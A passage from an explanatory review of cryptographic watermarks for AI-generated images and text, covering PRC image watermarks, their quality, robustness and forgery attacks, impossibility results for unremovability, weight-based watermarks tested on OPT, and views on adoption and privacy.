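The theorem implies that the PRC watermark preserves quality, provided the code is pseudorandom at the size used. To test this, Gunn and colleagues generated 500 images from captions in the COCO photograph collection and 500 from a set of prompts written for Stable Diffusion. They measured quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of the generated images with those of a reference set; lower is better. To measure variability, they generated 100 images for each of ten prompts and averaged a perceptual distance over all pairs of images from the same prompt. Higher scores mean more varied images.

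| Watermark | FID, COCO | FID, Stable Diffusion prompts | Variability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.40 | 63.46 | 0.757 |
| PRC | 76.60 | 63.74 | 0.759 |
| Tree-Ring | 77.34 | 68.72 | 0.741 |
| Gaussian Shading | 77.93 | 69.93 | 0.650 |

The PRC's FID scores were within about one standard error of the original model's. Of the nine watermarks compared, only the PRC preserved FID and two other quality scores on both sets of prompts.

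An independent test produced a different ranking. Pan, Guan and colleagues (2026) used 200 prompts in *MarkDiffusion*, a software toolkit for comparing image watermarks, and measured an FID of 35.9 for the PRC, 36.0 for Gaussian Shading and 32.3 for Tree-Ring. They give no score for unwatermarked images, so the results don't show whether the PRC reduced quality, but they don't support the claim that it beats the other two.

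Gunn and colleagues also trained an image classifier on 7,500 watermarked and 7,500 ordinary images. It eventually memorised the training images, but on new ones it was right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. The same classifier learned to recognise every other watermark they tried.

### The gap between the theorem and the implementation

The classifier's failure is little evidence that the watermark would withstand a determined attacker. Neural networks are bad at discovering parity checks, but a program can try them all. Most of the experiments used checks on t = 3 positions, and with 16,384 positions there are only about 7 × 10^11 such checks. Gunn and colleagues estimate that a brute-force attack takes on the order of n^(t−1) steps, where n is the number of positions. For t = 3 that is 2^28, or about 270 million, which is easy for an ordinary computer. They suggest t = 7 for real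 undetectability, which raises the figure to 2^84, and warn against using the current version where undetectability is critical, for example in steganography.

They kept t = 3 for its robustness. If 18% of the signs are wrong, as in Cloudflare's measurement, a check on three positions (t = 3) holds 63% of the time and a check on seven (t = 7) holds 52%. The key contains about 15,800 checks, and an unwatermarked image satisfies half of them on average, with a standard deviation of 63. Counting the satisfied checks would put the watermarked image 33 standard deviations above that average for t = 3, but only about 5 for t = 7. If editing raises the share of wrong signs to 30%, these figures fall to 8 and 0.2, and the count can no longer detect the watermark with t = 7. Gunn and colleagues found that t = 7 still works on unaltered images.

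Cloudflare ran into the same conflict in its experiments. Its engineers could make the code tolerate errors in 33% of the bits, but only with checks too sparse for the code to be strongly pseudorandom. With settings that were plausibly pseudorandom, it never tolerated more than 5%, less than the error from simple inversion alone. The engineers expected a larger latent to help, and suggested that some operators may not need cryptographic undetectability.

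An attacker who has the encoding key needs even less computation. Wang and colleagues also tried their attacks on Stable Diffusion and reported that detection can take only about four million (2^22) operations.

### Robustness

Gunn and colleagues tested the watermark against ten kinds of attack, from brightness changes to regeneration by another model. At a false-positive rate of 1%, no attack pushed detection below 99% while keeping FID under 70. Strong JPEG compression, at a quality setting of 20, lowered detection to 94% but left the images blurry and lacking detail. Researchers have since reported removing the watermark in some settings, so these results don't show the most an attacker can do.

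A false-positive rate of 1% is too high for a large platform, because it means wrongly flagging 10,000 of every million ordinary pictures. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Reject and Report*, tested the PRC watermark at a false-positive rate of one in a million. On COCO prompts, they detected all the watermarked images when unaltered, 96.9% after JPEG compression at quality 70, and 91.0% after a moderate blur.

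Pan and colleagues' results for compression and added noise were similarly good, but blurring almost completely defeated the watermark. Its F1 score, which combines missed detections and false alarms and is 1 at best, fell to 0.02. In the same test, Gunn and colleagues' own code scored 0.00 and Gaussian Shading scored 0.76. A heavier blur or a less accurate inversion could explain the difference from Wang and Sun's result.

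Gunn and colleagues did not test the watermark against rotation or cropping. These move the picture's contents relative to the latent, so the recovered signs no longer line up with the checks. *FARI* (2026), a paper on faster inversion, identifies such geometric changes as a weakness of Tree-Ring and the Gaussian Shading family, in which it includes the PRC watermark.

Yeh, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Intrinsic Limited Robustness of Latent-Based Watermarking* that the problem lies in inversion itself. Under idealised assumptions about the model, they prove that rotating, resizing or shifting a picture changes the recovered noise in ways that standard corrections can't undo. They also derive bounds that allow inversion to magnify small changes in the picture. They recommend adding watermarks to finished images instead.

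The objection about geometric changes is serious, but the more general conclusion goes too far. An upper bound on magnification limits how large the errors could become but doesn't show how large they usually are, and the PRC watermark survives many common edits. Yeh and colleagues also argue that a stronger signal requires a shift in the distribution of the noise, which lowers quality somewhat. But the PRC gets much of its robustness from error correction, without a visible shift. A watermark added after the image is generated also can't be undetectable in the same sense, because anyone with the original picture can see that it changed.

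### Forgery

A watermark can also do harm if someone adds it to an image the model never made. Gunn and colleagues tested one forgery attack that trains a classifier to recognise the watermark, then adjusts ordinary images until the classifier labels them as watermarked. The attack worked against Tree-Ring but not against the PRC, because the classifier could not learn to recognise the PRC watermark. They described their forgery experiments as limited.

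A different kind of forgery works because inversion requires no key. A forger with one watermarked picture can estimate its starting noise and reuse that noise for different content. Wang, Sun and colleagues found that the ordinary PRC detector accepted 95.6% of newly generated pictures that reused the noise and 99% of existing pictures altered to carry it. Undetectability doesn't prevent this, because the forger can copy the codeword without recognising it.

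Gunn and colleagues had suggested adding the digital signatures that Christ and Gunn proposed for text. To prevent copying, the signature has to depend on what the picture shows, but the server chooses the noise before the picture exists. Tripwire-WM, a scheme by Wang, Sun and colleagues, therefore generates every image twice. The server takes a 128-bit summary of the content from a draft and encodes it in the magnitudes of the noise. It either keeps each magnitude or swaps it for the mirror-image value in the distribution, so that the 10th percentile becomes the 90th. A secret random mask makes the swaps look random, so the noise keeps its normal distribution. The server then generates the final image from the new magnitudes and the draft's original signs.

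If the hidden summary doesn't match the picture, the detector reports a forgery. On COCO prompts, Tripwire-WM accepted 1.4% of the newly generated forgeries, none of the altered pictures, and 99.6% of genuine images. On the Stable Diffusion prompts, it accepted 13.4% of the newly generated forgeries. An earlier defence, SemBind, ties the signs to the content instead. It accepted about 17% of both kinds of forgery on COCO, and it doesn't warn the owner when it rejects one. Tripwire-WM roughly doubles the generation time. The network that writes its summaries also has to stay secret, and there is no cryptographic guarantee if it leaks.

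### Use in practice

No company appears to have announced a product that uses the PRC image watermark. Cloudflare published a demonstration but expected practical schemes to take some time. Rebuffi, Tran and colleagues report in *Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models* (2026) that industry prefers watermarks added to the pixels of finished images, because they work with any model. Meta's production system for video works this way, as its engineers describe in *video invisible watermarking at scale* (2025).

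The computation needed to detect the PRC watermark may also be a drawback. To check one picture, the detector has to run the diffusion model backwards, and the more accurate inversion that Gunn and colleagues used takes even longer. Cloudflare's rule of thumb is that checking a picture should take no more computation than generating one.

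## What can be guaranteed against removal, and Gunn's stated view

The watermarks described so far survive a limited amount of editing. Unremovability is a stronger property, meaning that no efficient attacker of a stated kind can remove the watermark while keeping the quality acceptable. In their 2023 paper, Christ and colleagues proved that an undetectable watermark for text cannot be unremovable against every efficient attacker.

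Their theorem applies to any model that lets users fix the start of a response. Such a user can request one token per query and get text with almost exactly the original model's distribution. After any given text, the watermarked model must choose the next token with nearly the same probabilities as the original model, or an observer could detect the difference by repeating the query. A response gathered one token at a time therefore carries no watermark. The argument doesn't depend on how the watermark works, so it also covers the 2024 watermark based on pseudorandom codes.

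Removal is expensive because the model has to process all the preceding text again for each new token, so the cost grows with the square of the length. At OpenAI's 2023 prices for GPT-4, 8,000 tokens cost $0.48 to generate normally, and Christ and colleagues calculated that removal would raise this to $960.36. They thought the attack was probably impractical for texts of reasonable size. By the same formula, though, a 1,000-token essay would cost about $15 instead of $0.06.

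An operator can also restrict the interface. In 2023, ChatGPT did not let users fix the start of a response. OpenAI's Playground did, but Christ and colleagues did not know whether its continuations had exactly the distribution the theorem requires.

Hanlin Zhang and coauthors made a broader argument in the same year that also covers watermarks that are not undetectable. As Christ and Gunn summarise it, having any response to a prompt makes it easier to produce a random one. A random response can't be watermarked, or the detector would have a high false-positive rate. So a watermarked model always gives some help to anyone who wants unwatermarked text. Their summary doesn't specify how much help, and a little may not be worth having. Barak, one of the coauthors, wrote in *The Impossibility of (Strong) Watermarking* (2023) that the result rules out strong watermarking but weak watermarking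 can still be useful for several applications. The Kempner Institute's *Watermarking in the Sand* draws the same distinction.

### Limiting the attacker

Gunn and coauthors respond by assuming an attacker with limited abilities. The slides Gunn prepared for the 2023 paper by Christ and colleagues start from the ideal that unwatermarked text should be provably hard to generate. They then point out that the adversary may be someone who "just knows how to speak coherently", such as a high school student. Someone who can write the essay themselves doesn't need to remove a watermark, and a sound detector must not flag what they write. Zhao, Gunn and colleagues (2024) make the same point formally in *SoK*, a survey of watermarking for AI-generated content, showing that a detector with a low false-positive rate can't still detect the watermark after an "edit" that replaces the original with something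 unrelated.

For images, Gunn and colleagues assume that the attacker is weaker than the provider and wants a high-quality result. An attacker who could generate equally good images would not need the provider's, and one who had to spoil an image to remove its watermark would have a reason to leave the watermark in place.

These assumptions identify who has a motive to remove a watermark, but they don't show that such a person will fail. Zhao and colleagues note that an attacker can use an inferior model to paraphrase text or regenerate an image. Gunn and colleagues' ICLR 2025 slides describe invisible watermarks in an image's pixels as provably removable with generative AI, and watermarks placed in the generation process as robust to regeneration. The evidence that the PRC watermark is robust comes from experiments with particular attacks.

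### A watermark in the weights

All these schemes depend on the operator controlling how the model draws its tokens. If the model's weights are public, users can run their own sampling code and avoid the watermark without losing quality. In *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (2024), Christ, Gunn, Tal Malkin of Columbia and Mariana Raykova of Google address this problem by putting the watermark in the weights themselves.

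The last layer of a language model computes the logit for each of the n tokens by adding a fixed number, called a bias, to a part that depends on the text so far. Before releasing the model, the operator changes the bias of each token i by an independent random number Δ_i, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation ε. The list of these numbers, Δ, is the detection key. Adding 0.5 to a token's bias multiplies its probability relative to an unchanged token by about 1.65.

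The scheme gives up undetectability because it makes the same tokens more or less likely in every response, which anyone who could compare the released model with the original would notice. In the 2023 slides, Christ and colleagues wrote that a model with an earlier watermark, which used a fixed list of favoured words, "prefers not to talk about bananas," and called this the watermark's main problem.

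An operator who suspects that someone has copied and altered the model can check its weights. If the suspect model has biases c and the original had biases b, the detector computes

(c − b) · Δ,

multiplying each token's change by its secret perturbation and adding up the results. For the released model this is the sum of the squares of the Δ_i, or about ε²n. The detector flags a model whose score exceeds a set fraction of that value, provided its biases are not too far from the released ones.

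The operator can also test text alone, by adding up Δ_i over its distinct tokens. Counting each token once protects a writer who happens to repeat a word the watermark favours. For unwatermarked text with 100 distinct tokens and ε = 0.5, the total has mean 0 and standard deviation 5. If the watermarked model always chose among many equally likely tokens, the average Δ_i of a chosen token would be ε², or 0.25, and the total would be about 25. Real watermarked text is more predictable, so its total is lower.

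### The gap between embedding and removal

Christ and colleagues define unremovability through a game. A challenger draws a secret key, watermarks some original content and gives the result to an adversary, who returns an altered version. The adversary wins if the detector misses the watermark and the quality loss stays within a set limit. The watermark is unremovable if every efficient adversary has a negligible chance of winning.

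For the biases, they measure quality loss as the Euclidean distance from the original list. Embedding the watermark moves the list a distance of order ε√n. They prove that, under an assumption about what the adversary knows, removing the watermark from the weights requires a change of order εn/√log n. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and ignoring constants, removing the watermark takes a change about 57 times as large as embedding it.

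The gap exists because the list has so many dimensions. To remove the watermark, an adversary has to move the biases back towards their original values, along the direction of Δ. If the adversary doesn't know that direction, nearly all of any change they make will be perpendicular to it. For example, random noise with five times the watermark's standard deviation would typically change the weight detector's score by only about 2%.

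### Tests on OPT

Christ and colleagues tested detection from text on two models from Meta's OPT family, with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. They asked for stories, essays and code of up to 300 tokens. Another language model, Mistral-7B Instruct, scored the quality of the responses out of 100 and gave unwatermarked text an average of 60.

The detector found at least 80% of the smaller model's watermarked responses when ε was 0.5 or more. A simpler detector, which only counted tokens with positive perturbations, did much worse. The tests included only responses with at least 20 distinct tokens. They used false-positive rates of 1% and 5%, which are far too high to support an accusation against anyone. Christ and colleagues present the tests as a test of feasibility and acknowledge that some watermarks added during sampling are easier to detect.

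They then simulated an attack on the larger model by adding more random noise to its biases:

| Standard deviation of added noise | Result |
|---|---|
| ε | Detection stayed above 80% for ε of at least 0.6 |
| 2ε | At ε = 1, quality fell to 0 out of 100, with detection still at least 50% |
| 5ε | Quality was nearly 0 for ε of at least 0.6, and detection mostly failed |

Christ and colleagues conclude that the attack lowers detection to 50% only by reducing quality to zero. Detection failed under the heaviest noise largely because the damaged model repeated itself so much that too few distinct tokens were left to count. The watermark also remained detectable after a moderate share of tokens were randomly substituted.

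This is good evidence against an attacker who adds noise blindly, but the theorem already predicts that such an attacker will do badly. The experiment also shows that distance is only a rough measure of quality. Noise at five times the watermark's size ruined the model, although the theorem's removal threshold is roughly ten times further away. The tests don't address the more important question of whether someone with partial knowledge of the original could remove the watermark with a small change.

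The guarantee is also weak for short texts, because the bound on missed detections shrinks exponentially in ε⁴ times the number of distinct tokens. At ε = 0.3, Christ and colleagues calculate that the bound is uninformative below about 125 distinct tokens, and most of their responses had fewer than 100.

### What the proof assumes about the attacker

The theorem assumes that an attacker who has seen the released model believes each token's original bias is normally distributed around the released value, with standard deviation ε. This would be right for someone with no other information about the original biases. Christ and colleagues argue that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because an attacker who knew enough about good text could train a new model and ignore the released one.

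The assumption fails completely if the original model is public, because the difference between the two models' lists of biases is Δ, the key. Anyone with both models could then restore the original, detect the watermark in other people's text, or write text that carries it. The scheme can therefore protect only a model whose unwatermarked version has never been released.

A close relative, such as an earlier version of the same model, can reveal nearly as much. Suppose its biases differ from the original's by independent random amounts half the size of the watermark's changes. An attacker who used this information optimally could cut the weight detector's score by about 80%, and the altered model would be closer to the original than the released one was. Developers often publish several versions of a model, so this is a realistic concern.

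Many language models have no output biases. Everyone knows that the original values in these models were zero, so adding biases would reveal the key. An operator would have to hide the perturbations in other weights. The theorem about weights applies to any list of numbers that the attacker is uncertain about in the required way, but the text detector needs each perturbation to belong to one token.

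The same assumption undermines the guarantee for text. Anyone with the released model can compute how likely it is to generate each token. If, given that model, every perturbation is as likely to be negative as positive, then the perturbations of the tokens it generates must average zero, and the text detector has no signal to detect. The published proof gets a positive average by replacing a factor with its upper bound for every token, which is valid only where the perturbation is positive. The theorem about weights does not rely on this step.

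The text detector still works in the experiments because people know something about language. If a word appears much more often in the released model's text than in ordinary English, that word probably has a positive perturbation. But an attacker can make the same inference, which violates an assumption of the proof.

The text theorem is also limited to attackers who change only the biases. Christ and colleagues argue informally that someone who removed the watermark by changing other weights could use the new model to learn which biases to change, and leave a formal treatment to later work. They did not test fine-tuning, in which users train a downloaded model further on their own data, but they mention that Gu and coauthors trained a different watermark into a model's weights and found that fine-tuning destroyed it. Zhao and colleagues, including Christ and Gunn, still list watermarking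 for open models as unsolved.

### Views on adoption and use

There is no readily available thesis, interview or recorded talk in which Gunn gives a personal view on how watermarks should be used, so the views below come from joint work.

Gunn, Zhao and Song give two reasons companies have been slow to adopt watermarks. Some customers, such as students using AI for their classes, will pay more for unwatermarked content, so a company that adds a watermark may lose business. Existing watermarks also reduce quality, and Gunn and colleagues doubt that a developer would accept any observable change to a model that cost more than $100 million to train. An undetectable watermark solves the quality problem, but customers may still object to being identifiable.

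They propose giving the detection key only to mass distributors of information, such as Meta and X. These companies could filter large-scale disinformation without interfering with people's private use of AI. The watermark would then reduce the value of the content only for "bad actors".

This is a sensible way to make watermarks acceptable to customers, but a teacher without the key can't check an essay, which was one of the uses that motivated the 2023 paper. It also requires a lot of trust in the platforms. With the parity-check code, someone who obtained the key could evade detection by changing very few bits.

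The law may require wider access to detection. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated output in a machine-readable format. According to Zhao and colleagues, California's AI Transparency Act, due to take effect in 2026, requires providers to put hidden disclosures in images, video and audio, and to offer the public a tool for detecting them. A provider could run such a tool online and keep the key secret, the situation ideal PRCs are meant for.

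Publishing the detection key itself is harder. *Security, Privacy, and Provenance for Generative AI* (Fairoze, 2026), a Berkeley dissertation by another of the survey's coauthors, shows that an image watermark can in principle be both robust and publicly detectable. But the construction needs a robust way to summarise an image's content, which Fairoze considers infeasible with current machine learning.

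In the 2023 paper, Christ and colleagues wrote that falsely accusing people of using language models should be "completely unacceptable". Zhao and colleagues likewise want the guarantee against false positives to hold for any content. Even a perfect detector would leave some cases unclear, such as the example in the 2023 slides of someone who has a chatbot correct the grammar of an email or make it more formal.

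Zhao and colleagues call watermarking "not a silver bullet" for the risks of generative AI. It could identify AI content everywhere only if every provider took part, preferably with a common standard. But they think even a watermark that is easy to remove can be useful, since most users probably won't try to remove it. For example, a developer may want to keep AI-generated images out of a training set, and the people who made those images usually have no reason to hide where they came from.

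They also warn that watermarks can harm the people who use AI. A provider could hide a user's ID in every image they generate. If the user later posted one of these images from an anonymous account, anyone with access to the detector could link the account to the user. Undetectability makes this worse because the user could not notice the mark.
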